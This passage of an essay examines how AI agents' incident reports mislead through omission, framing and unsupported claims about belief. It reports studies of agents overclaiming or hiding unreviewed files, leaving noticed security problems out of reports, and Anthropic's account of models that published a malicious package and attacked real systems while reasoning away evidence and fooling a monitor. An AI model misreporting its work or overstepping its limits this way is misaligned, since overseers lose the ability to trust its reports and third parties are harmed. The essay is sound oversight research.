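Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be positive. Repair doesn't have to be positive when divergence is high, so that half of the result is informative. The measure is coarse, because editing the wrong file counts the same as editing the right one, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about intent. Still, drift toward the plan is bad for anyone investigating an incident.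 The agent in the invented log presumably planned to edit the script, test it in staging and commit the change. A report that followed that plan would leave out events 5 to 9.

### Reviews that skipped files

An omission is easier to judge when the user has asked for the missing information. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents large sets of files to review and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five assignments, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 files of mathematical proofs. Every set fit in the models' context windows. Twelve models attempted each assignment 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three assignments, leaving 1,140 runs.

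Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent's tool calls returned even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A judge model sorted the reports from those 774 incomplete runs into three classes. An explicit overclaim is a report that states the agent read everything. An omission is a report that makes no such claim but doesn't disclose the gap. An admission is a report that discloses that the review was partial. Smyth and colleagues call overclaims and omissions misleading, and 80.4% of the incomplete runs produced one or the other.

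| Type of run | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Omission | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admission | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| All files touched | 366 | n/a | 32.4% |

A claim-by-claim check against the transcript could catch the overclaims, because the transcript contradicts them. It would pass a report that left out the gap, as long as the claims it did make were true. Among its incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 overclaimed in 59.0% and never left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 overclaimed in only 9.8% but left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%. Ranking the models only by false statements would put Grok-4.6 well ahead, even though its reports misled the reader more often overall.

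The last column of the table shows what readers could miss by relying on the reports. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each assignment, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. They missed the most defects in runs that ended in an admission, but readers of those reports knew that the review was unfinished. Readers of reports from overclaiming runs had no reason to look again, although agents in those runs missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents in runs that touched every file.

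A model that has read a file may still describe it inaccurately. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. Someone reading only the report would see a valid argument and could not tell that the proof in the file was defective.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when they had to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which work under their direction. Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because it cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among incomplete reviews, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

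None of these rates should be applied to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues built demanding assignments because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the assignments mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against that model. The results are better evidence that current agents from several companies will hide a gap in their work, without instruction or pressure, than of how often they do it.

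### Mentioned but not explained

Coverage counts every event a report mentions, even if the reader learns almost nothing about it. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what a reader can find out from a report. At the Chinese technology company Tencent, they had agents work on 37 real programming problems in four stages: investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, a model used the full record of the run to write questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed and what risks remained. The same model then answered 4,799 of these questions using different materials.

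It answered 92.7% of the questions correctly with the full record, but only 52.0% with just the agent's reports and the user's instructions. The text visible in the terminal window, which a diligent supervisor could have scrolled through, raised this to 73.6%. The agents themselves answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly, so a supervisor who knew what to ask could have obtained most of the missing information. Even for 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, accuracy was 34.8 points lower with the reports than with the full record.

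One run resembles the invented log on a smaller scale. The agent tried to compare its repair with the original code, but its command undid the repair and then crashed before any test ran. The agent restored its work from temporary backups and tried again. Its reports describe the eventual results but omit the accident. The accident caused no harm, but a supervisor might want to know that the agent runs commands that can erase its own work.

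Two annotators then examined a sample of 195 facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover. Most often, the report mentioned the fact but without enough detail to answer the question (55% or 59% of cases by weighted estimate, depending on the annotator). Adding a bare mention of a fact to a report made no detectable difference to the answers. In the invented case, "the agent modified some production data" would count as covering event 7, but the head of engineering would not learn from it that the agent had deleted 340 rows.

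The size of the gap depends on the questions. A model wrote them from the full record, so they favour a reader who has that record, and some are about details that few supervisors would want, such as the names of two test scripts. A second set of questions, which a DeepSeek model wrote, answered and graded, produced a gap of 39.8 points against the original 40.7, so the gap does not depend on a single model's habits.

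### The objection that every summary omits

A summary is meant to leave things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich concede that a report that referred to every action would be as long as the log, and few reviewers would read it. On this view, an omission of 0.906 or a score of 52.0% is a normal result of summarising.

Length explains only part of the loss. Xu and colleagues gave a model access to the full record and had it rewrite a subset of the reports at about the same length. The share of questions a reader could answer rose from 67.2% to 75.5%, so some of the original material was less informative than what replaced it.

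An omission is a fault when the missing event is material. The U.S. Supreme Court considered how to judge this in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a case about a document sent to shareholders before a vote on a takeover. The document cited an investment bank selectively, reporting its favourable opinion of the deal but leaving out unfavourable information from a later letter by the same bank. The Court called a missing fact material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would have treated it as important in casting their votes. It overturned a lower court's ruling that the omissions were material as a matter of law, and it did not find that the shareholders had been misled.

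The lower court had used a looser test, under which a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Court rejected that test because companies afraid of liability would bury their shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information" (quoted in Bracewell's *Materiality in Review*, 2024, a law firm's guide). If a company punished every omission in an incident report, its head of engineering would likewise get reports full of trivial detail.

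In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (Sotomayor, 2024), the Court held that a securities rule against omissions that make a company's statements misleading covers half-truths but not pure omissions of material facts. In the opinion's illustration, as reported by the legal site JD Supra, a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission if he says nothing about it, and tells a half-truth if he says to his parents that he had dessert. "The agent restored 338 rows from backup" is also a half-truth. The legal distinction shouldn't excuse silence in an incident report, though, because the reviewer commissions the report to learn what went wrong.

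The evidence against self-reports holds when only important facts are counted. Xu and colleagues had two models pick out the questions that would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 questions that both picked, a reader with the reports answered 55.3% correctly and a reader with the full record answered 91.4% correctly, a gap nearly as large as on the full set of questions.

In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a routine data task in a folder where they had planted an untrusted program. The program ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 49 of those 62 the final report didn't mention the security problem. In 46 of the 62, the agent had written something during the task that showed awareness of the risk. Since only 13 reports mentioned the problem, at least 33 agents noted it while working and then left it out. Three of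 the 13 reports denied that the program had run, including one from a trial in which an independent monitor had recorded it running 19 times.

The planted program only wrote a harmless marker file, and some agents may have decided it wasn't worth reporting. If so, they made that decision for the user, who never learned about the program.

### Who decides what is material

A judge applies the Supreme Court's test in hindsight, when the missing letter is already part of the evidence. The reviewer of an incident report has not seen the missing event, so the writer has to predict what would change the reviewer's mind. The reviewer can't check that prediction from the report alone.

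Which events matter also depends on the decision, and one report may have to serve several readers with different decisions to make. Events 6 to 9 are the ones that matter for deciding whether the agent keeps its access. A security team deciding whether to replace the production password would care most about event 5, in which the agent opened the file containing it. An engineer deciding whether to use the repaired script needs to know about the skipped test in event 4. Even the head of engineering might reasonably add event 1, the instruction to stay in staging, because without it a reader can't tell that the connection to production broke a rule.

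Researchers can decide in advance which facts matter. Giannouris and colleagues reviewed all 960 of their facts by hand and kept those that could plausibly affect the decision, and Smyth and colleagues planted the defects themselves. Real incidents don't come with a list of the important facts, and the two models that Xu and colleagues used to label importance disagreed on about one question in seven. No human supervisors took part in that labelling, so it is unclear how well either model's labels match what supervisors need.

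Sometimes the agent writing a report doesn't know enough to judge whether a fact matters. In another run that Xu and colleagues describe, an agent repairing Django, a widely used web framework, found a remaining risk. On sites with certain customised user accounts, a user who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. The agent's reports did not convey this. Whether the risk is material depends on whether the site has such accounts, which its owner would know and the agent might not. It is better for the agent to report the condition and let the owner judge.

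An organisation can leave less to the writer's judgment by deciding in advance that some kinds of event must always be reported. It might require every report to list all access to production, deletions, password use and alerts. In the invented case, this rule would bring events 5 to 9 into the report without relying on a model to judge what matters. The rule would miss kinds of event that nobody had foreseen, and a list long enough to anticipate everything would again give readers too much detail.

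The report can at least disclose what it leaves out in one line, such as "This report omits five events, none of which touched the production database or its password." This gives the security team and the engineer a reason to ask for more, and anyone with the log can check it.

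## Framing: the same facts, a different judgement

The head of engineering could receive either of these accounts of what happened in production:

- The severe account: "The agent entered the production database against instructions, deleted 340 rows and failed to restore two of them."
- The mild account: "During work on the migration script, 340 rows were affected, of which 99.4% were recovered."

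The log supports every claim in both accounts. It would not support "lost two rows for good", because nothing in it rules out a later recovery. But a reader of the severe account would probably suspend the agent's access, while a reader of the mild account might not realise there was a decision to make.

Framing is the part of this difference that comes from wording, order and emphasis. The mild account also leaves out the production database and the broken instruction, but a comparison with the list of material events would reveal those omissions. Framing is harder to detect. Researchers also use the word in more than one sense.

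### Equivalent facts and selected facts

The narrower sense of framing comes from experiments on choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% preferred the certain option. A second group saw the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group preferred the certain option, although saving 200 people out of 600 means losing 400.

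Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. The wording helps set the reference point. "99.4% were recovered" encourages the reader to start from the moment after the deletion, when every restored row is a gain, while "failed to restore two of them" encourages the reader to start from the intact database, so that the two missing rows are a loss. Both describe the same outcome, in which 338 of 340 rows (about 99.4%) were restored.

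The wider sense comes from the study of news. In Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", which means more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can do this through placement, repetition or familiar associations, and can use a frame to define the problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. The severe account includes the first three in one sentence, where the problem is unauthorised access, the cause is the agent, and the agent broke a rule. The remedy is obvious without being stated. In the mild account, the problem is a disturbance during a migration, nobody in particular caused it, and the recovery went well. The obvious remedy is to test migrations more carefully.

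Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar distinguish equivalence framing, which presents logically equivalent information in different ways, from emphasis framing, which changes the content of the message. A writer can use equivalence framing for almost any incident. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* points out that most political issues involve some quantity that can be expressed in several equivalent ways, and the same is true of outages and deletions.

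Entman treats omission as part of framing, since a frame directs attention away from whatever it leaves out. Separating the two is more useful for someone checking a report, because they have different remedies. A reviewer can ask for a missing fact, but has no reason to ask for one that the report already states in a flattering way.

| Severe account | Mild account | What differs |
|---|---|---|
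| Two of 340 rows not restored | 99.4% of 340 rows recovered | Equivalence framing |
| Opens with the agent entering production | Opens with the work on the script | Emphasis framing |
| "The agent deleted" | "Rows were affected" | Partly omission: no actor and a vaguer verb |
| Names production and the instruction | Mentions neither | Omission |

A more careful writer could add the missing facts and keep the mild tone: "While repairing the migration script, the agent restored 99.4% of the 340 rows that it had deleted from the production database, which was outside its instructions." This version contains every fact in the severe account and would pass both a claim check and a check for omissions. But the restoration is in the main clause, while the deletion and the broken instruction are in subordinate clauses.

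### Wording and blame

Research on accidents has studied choices much like the one between "the agent deleted 340 rows" and "340 rows were affected". Linguists call a description agentive if its subject is a person acting on something, as in "she toppled the candle". "The candle toppled" is non-agentive.

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about a Mrs Smith whose napkin caught fire in a restaurant. About half read an agentive version and the rest a non-agentive one, with the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Readers of the agentive version blamed Mrs Smith more, with an average rating of 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 4.01 for the others. They also thought she should pay 36% more towards the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689). Both effects were about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53 for blame and 0.52 for money), which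 psychologists usually call medium-sized.

A second experiment tested whether an official finding of blame would override the effect of the wording. Another 179 students learned that an independent panel had rated Mrs Smith's blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. Average payments rose with the rating, from $426 to $615 to $974. But the agentive version still raised the average payment by $153, or 26%, and Fausey and Boroditsky found no sign that this effect depended on the panel's rating. A head of engineering who already has someone else's severity rating may therefore still be influenced by the report's wording.

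The third experiment is the most relevant to reviewers who have access to a log. It used the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. Some of the 589 participants only read about the incident, while others also watched a six-second video of it before or after reading. Participants who read agentive wording assigned Timberlake 38.8% of the blame, compared with 30.5% for those who read non-agentive wording. They also proposed a fine 53% higher. Seeing the video made no detectable difference to the effect of the wording, so access to the evidence does not necessarily cancel the effect of framing.

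Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the first two experiments in English with a large American sample and replicated the original findings, but their results in Croatian were mixed. Posavec (2023), in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, a master's thesis from Zagreb, gives the effect on blame as d = 0.58 for the Americans and 0.18 for the Croatians. Posavec then wrote 13 new accident stories in Croatian and tested them on 462 people. Agentive wording changed the blame in four of the stories and the penalty in none. The English evidence on written stories comes mainly from the story about Mrs Smith's napkin, so other changes of verb may not shift blame by half a standard deviation.

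### When nobody is the subject

*Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test that used a story closer to an incident report. The researchers randomly assigned 2,402 people to one of four versions of a short news story about a killing by the police. The headline in the plainest version was "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man on Friday night." In the passive version, the man "was killed by a police officer". The other two versions did not name the officer as the killer and said only that the man "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" or "died in an officer-involved shooting".

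The passive voice alone made no significant difference. Removing the officer as the explicit actor reduced the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13%. It also reduced support for penalties within the police department by 7% and for legal penalties by 8%. For comparison, Moreno-Medina and colleagues told some readers that the man had reportedly been armed, which most people would consider a material fact. This reduced the share who held the officer responsible by the same 9 points, but it reduced support for those penalties much more, by 19% and 22%.

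Omission may explain part of this result, since "died in an officer-involved shooting" doesn't establish who shot whom, and Moreno-Medina and colleagues concede that their versions do not carry equivalent information. But when they asked participants to retell the story, 92% of those who had read the plainest version said that an officer had shot or killed the man, and the figure was about the same for "was killed in an officer-involved shooting". Most of those readers had understood who did it, so that wording probably changed how they reacted to the fact. With "died", the figure was 16 points lower, and some readers had evidently missed the fact altogether. "340 rows were affected" is closer to "died", because it removes the actor and blurs the action.

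Participants also copied the grammar in their retellings. Those who had read "died in an officer-involved shooting" were 35 points less likely to use the active voice a few minutes later than those who had read the plainest version. Something similar may happen between institutions. Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared official statements from six police departments with television coverage of the same shootings, and found that vaguer statements were associated with vaguer coverage. An AI-written postmortem could also pick up a frame from its sources. If the agent's commit message describes the deleted rows as "stale", a drafting tool may repeat the word, and the head of engineering may then use it in a meeting.

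Wording can also reflect a judgement that the writer has already made. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports that participants who thought the outcome of an event they had watched was intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs when describing it. Fausey and Boroditsky found that in the records of London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913, cases with the phrase "broke it" ended in a guilty verdict 76% of the time, against 70% for "it broke". The phrase may have influenced the court, or witnesses may have spoken more directly when the defendant was more obviously guilty. A reader of an incident report can't tell whether "the agent deleted" reflects a considered view of the evidence or a habit of style.

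In a self-report, agentive wording could even make readers judge the agent less harshly. Posavec describes a 2019 experiment by Wang and McGlone in which readers of an agentive apology judged the behaviour less harmful and less intentional, and thought the person was accepting more responsibility. Readers might therefore be more lenient towards an agent that writes "I deleted 340 rows" than one that writes "the agent deleted 340 rows". We can only guess whether this effect carries over from people's apologies to an AI agent's admissions of fault, but the possibility is a reason not to treat frank wording as proof of a fair account.

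### How often models change the framing

These experiments show that wording can affect how readers judge the same facts. The evidence on how often language models change the framing of what they summarise is weaker.

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles. They counted a summary as framed if it gave the article an identifiable interpretation, for example by using evaluative wording, assigning responsibility, or selectively emphasising or omitting information. In one example, the human summary reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A system wrote instead that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products.

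Three OpenAI models labelled each summary as framed or not framed by majority vote. To estimate how far to trust this jury, a specialist in framing analysis labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert on uncertain cases. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels, but they also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had passed. Pastorino and Moosavi corrected each system's score accordingly:

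framing rate = 0.778 × (share labelled framed) + 0.163 × (share labelled not framed)

If the jury labels half of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is 0.389 + 0.0815, or about 47%. No system's corrected rate can be below 16.3% or above 77.8%, so the correction shrinks the differences between systems. It also assumes that the jury makes the same kinds of mistake on every system and every topic, and 320 examples spread over 27 systems are too few to establish that.

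The journalists' own summaries had a framing rate of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science, the topic they framed least. Nearly all the more capable models exceeded the journalists' rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science. Small models often scored below the journalists, though Pastorino and Moosavi suspect that some of those summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Models with extra training on this kind of BBC summary had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions. Developers can therefore probably reduce framing by training on suitable examples, at least for short news summaries.

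*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure. A model classified the tone of each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any difference between the two counted as a framing change. Across 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, tone changed in 21.86% of summaries. Complete reversals were rare. In the interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral (8.9% to 13.1% of summaries, depending on the model), followed by neutral to negative (7.3% to 8.6%).

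Reviewers of incident reports should worry most about softened negative material, but comparing a report's tone with the log's is a poor way to find it, because a log has almost no tone. "340 rows were affected" would match the neutral log, while a report that called the deletion serious would count as a framing change. One remedy Alessa and colleagues tried was to make the model less likely to choose words associated with negative sentiment. That may be sensible for product reviews, but in an incident report it could lead the model to write "affected" instead of "deleted".

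Alessa and colleagues also found that in 5.94% of cases, the summary resembled the first third of the source noticeably more than the middle third. The first third of the invented log contains the instruction, a test run and an edit to the script, and everything that went wrong comes later.

The percentages are weak evidence about current models because all these systems are old. Pastorino and Moosavi's range from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and the Claude 3 generation, and Alessa and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini. The more recent JANUS experiment supports the same conclusion, however, since models with an institutional goal changed the order and wording of the facts far more than the selection. If newer models rarely omit an awkward fact from a short list, framing makes up a larger share of the remaining risk.

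Wording can change who seems to be at fault even when the writer has no motive to mislead. Posavec recounts a police interview in which a Spanish-speaking suspect said he had dropped somebody he was carrying on the stairs, using a construction that marks an event as accidental. The interpreter put it into ordinary agentive English, and the officer took it for an admission of guilt. When a model turns log lines into fluent prose, every sentence involves the same sort of choice.

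### Why a claim check cannot certify a fair report

The case against relying on claim checks alone has four premises:

1. The log supports every claim in the severe account and every claim in the complete mild account.
2. Reviewers who read one account would, on average, judge the agent differently from reviewers who read the other.
3. The events are the same, so the difference comes from the writing, and at least one account moves its readers further than the events justify.
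4. A claim check gives both accounts a perfect score.

It follows that a perfect score does not establish that a report is fair.

Premise 2 is the most doubtful. Nobody has tested these two accounts on heads of engineering. The complete mild account names the agent as the one that deleted the rows, so the findings about missing actors don't apply to it directly. The accounts still differ in their numbers and order, but people given the disease problem were choosing between risks rather than judging blame. An experienced engineer might also convert 99.4% of 340 into two missing rows without thinking about it.

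But the argument needs only one pair of accurate reports that lead readers to different verdicts, and the two reports of Mrs Smith's fire are such a pair. Both describe the same accident and would pass a claim check, yet readers of one would charge her $247 more. The Super Bowl experiment answers most of a strict checker's possible objection that "the candle toppled" leaves out who toppled it, because participants who watched the video could see who did what, and the wording still affected them.

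A subtler objection to premise 3 is that readers may be right to respond to a frame. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, discusses the proposal that two equivalent descriptions convey different "reference point information". A writer who reports that 99.4% of the rows were recovered suggests that this is a good result, perhaps because most such recoveries go worse. A reader who becomes less worried is drawing a reasonable inference from the wording. On this view, the two accounts are not equivalent, because each implies something beyond the facts it states.

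That makes claim checking harder. If "99.4% recovered" implies that the recovery went well by normal standards, that implication may be false, and the log of one incident doesn't show what is normal. A checker that splits the sentence into facts will extract the percentage and miss the implication. The inference is also reasonable only if the writer knows what is normal and chose the wording for that reason, and a reader can't assume either about a model.

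Claim checks are still worth running, since a report can contain false statements as well as a slant. The "growing scandal" in South Africa might well fail a claim check if the article described no scandal. But Entman argues that journalists can follow all the rules of objective reporting and still produce a story whose dominant frame keeps most readers from a balanced view. Adding a few opposing facts doesn't fix this. Entman proposes that stories should make two or more interpretations equally accessible to an inattentive reader.

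### Fixed words, named actors and mandatory fields

No wording is neutral. The severe account is a frame too, so an organisation cannot get a report without a frame. Tversky and Kahneman's comparison with eyesight suggests a more modest standard. The relative height of two mountains should not appear to reverse when the viewer moves. Similarly, a reviewer's verdict should not depend on which of several accurate reports they receive. An organisation can get closer to that standard by leaving the writer fewer choices.

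It could start with a fixed vocabulary in which a deletion is always "deleted" and never "affected" or "cleaned up". It could require every action to have a named actor, which rules out "rows were affected" and also rules out "the migration deleted 340 rows". Posavec cites research on newspaper reports of traffic deaths that found the same device there, with "the vehicle" standing in for the driver. Finally, it could require certain fields in every report, filled in here for the invented incident:

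| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction in force | Work in staging only (event 1) |
| Systems entered | Production, by the agent (event 6) |
| Data deleted | 340 rows, by the agent (event 7) |
| Data restored | 338 rows, by the agent (event 9) |
| Data still missing at the end of the log | 2 rows |
| Alerts | One; cause not recorded (event 8) |

The reader sees the numbers of restored and missing rows together, so neither replaces the other. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggests this may help. They asked 150 people to make two choices between gambles, and 73% picked a combination that was $10 worse than another available combination, whether they won or lost. The mistake disappeared when a different group of 86 people saw the same combinations already added up, and none of them chose the worse one.

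Such rules also have a bias. Posavec reports that in 2020 Vesel criticised a US Forest Service guide to writing accident investigation reports, which told authors to be brief and always use active verbs for causes. Vesel warned that this makes readers more likely to blame the people involved and ignore the circumstances. The form above has the same weakness. It names only the agent, but somebody also left a production password in a file that the agent could open. The log doesn't record who did that or when, so a rule that ties each field to a logged action will never produce that person's name. A field for "conditions that made this possible" would help, but filling it in takes the kind of judgement that the form was meant to avoid.

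Wording rules are also hard to enforce. After the murder of George Floyd, the Associated Press advised reporters not to describe police shootings in neutral language. HuffPost's *Major Media Outlets Can’t Stop Describing Police Violence As ‘Officer-Involved’ Incidents* reports that the guidance didn't work. Software can be stricter than an editor and reject any draft that contains a banned word, but a writer, human or machine, can find a new euphemism faster than anyone can update the list. Most reports will also still open with a free-text summary, and in the television coverage that Moreno-Medina and colleagues studied, the gap in obscuring language between police killings and other killings was widest in the first sentence.

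The choice of words can't determine how much the two missing rows matter. They might be test entries that nobody needs, or the records of the company's two largest customers. "Two rows" is accurate in either case, and the head of engineering will have to find out which rows they are before the afternoon.

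## Statements about what the model believed or intended

Suppose the report on the database says that the agent deleted 340 production rows, "believing it was in staging." The head of engineering would probably see an honest mistake, and might have the databases relabelled instead of suspending the agent. Event 7 records the deletion, but nothing in the log shows what the agent believed. The log could be the same whether the agent misread the password file or knew it was connecting to production.

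Nothing records a model's beliefs, so a writer has to infer them from what the model did and wrote. The model's own words are the most convenient evidence. If the model wrote "I'm in staging, so this is safe" before a deletion, many writers would report as fact that it believed this, although something else may have led to the deletion.

In 2026 Anthropic published an inference of this kind about its own models, and withdrew it six weeks later.

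### "Claude believed"

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The incidents took place during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

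In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 read that employees of the fictional target company installed a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model set out to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it tried to get a phone number to sign up for email, and looked for money to pay for the number. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

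Anthropic wrote that Claude "believed the package registry it was using to be part of the simulation". It judged the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. It argued that the models had been wrong about their surroundings, "arguably reasonably", and had otherwise done what the exercise asked. If so, the people who left the connection open were mainly at fault. This argument depends on what the models believed, and the evidence for that was mostly what they had written.

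The same report contained evidence that should have made Anthropic more cautious. Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic also conceded that a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised that the package was real.

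Later news coverage left out these details. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation". A few days later The Record, a cybersecurity news site, attributed a different belief to the agent, writing that it "mistakenly believed it was operating within its guardrails".

More careful wording was possible even at that stage. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that Mythos 5 had also attacked real people during one of the institute's tests. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute saying it could not "yet be certain when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

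### The withdrawal

Anthropic changed its position in two steps. On August 31, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment failures in the incidents but left open how much the models had known. On September 9, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the original claim. Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

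| | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Why Mythos 5 published the package | It believed the registry was simulated | Its reasoning favoured that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it |
| Kind of failure | Closer to operational than to alignment | A configuration error, plus two forms of misalignment |
| Main evidence | The models' written reasoning and actions | The same, plus follow-up questions, edited replays and interpretability tools |
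| The research model that stopped its attack | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly a lucky outcome |

The two forms of misalignment are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning, so the second account does not replace "it believed" with "it knew" and leaves the model's state of mind less certain than the first did.

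### Reading the reasoning

Anthropic first examined the chain of thought. In its reasoning during the task, Mythos 5 treated the results of 72% of its actions as part of the simulation, and for another 27% it did not address whether they were simulated or real. It clearly labeled a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases (1%). At action 81, for example, it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI "smells like the REAL internet", but by action 82 it was again fairly confident that it was in a simulation.

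Anthropic then showed each tool output, without the preceding transcript, to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so during the incident.

The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The separate instances answered a direct question, while the original run counted only if it raised the matter unprompted. The separate instances also lacked the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation.

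An agent that expects to be in a simulation should become less sure of this as it meets signs that it is on the real internet. Suppose it starts out 95% sure, which is odds of 19 to 1, and then meets a sign that is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall to 19 to 3, so it should still be 86% sure. After five independent signs of the same strength, the odds are 19 to 243, and it should be only 7% sure. Real signs are not independent, because a designer who copies one detail of the internet may well copy others, so its confidence should fall more slowly than this, but each sign should still lower it. Mythos 5 often treated such signs as evidence for the simulation instead. When security scanners installed its package, for example, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

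Chain of thought is limited in a more basic way, because models do not always write down everything that influences them, as Anthropic acknowledges. The reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. It persuaded one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the chain of thought and about 50% without it.

### Asking the model

In the second method, researchers cut off the transcript at some point, insert a question from a human and sample the model's answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package. No new information in between had made a simulation more likely.

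The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans. Another possible explanation is that the word "private" prompted confessions by implying there was something to confess. Either way, a report that quotes one answer should include the wording of the question.

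Sometimes the model admitted a small chance of harm, and the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it retreated to saying its environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

Anthropic argues that because such answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That doesn't quite follow, because a model might change its mind between answers, as a person under questioning can. The contradictions still show that no single answer is reliable evidence of what the model believed before anyone asked.

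Leading questions swayed Claude Opus 4.7 even more. It had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When then asked who had granted that authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's production system, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted.

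### Changing the evidence and replaying the run

The third method depends less on the model's account of itself. If Mythos 5 published the package because it believed the registry was simulated, evidence that the registry was real should have made it less likely to go ahead. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which means editing the transcript, restarting the model from that point and recording what it does next.

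The researchers added clues, such as genuine certificate information, just before the model committed to its plan. Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its intended environment about 45% of the time, much as before. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at the real index or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

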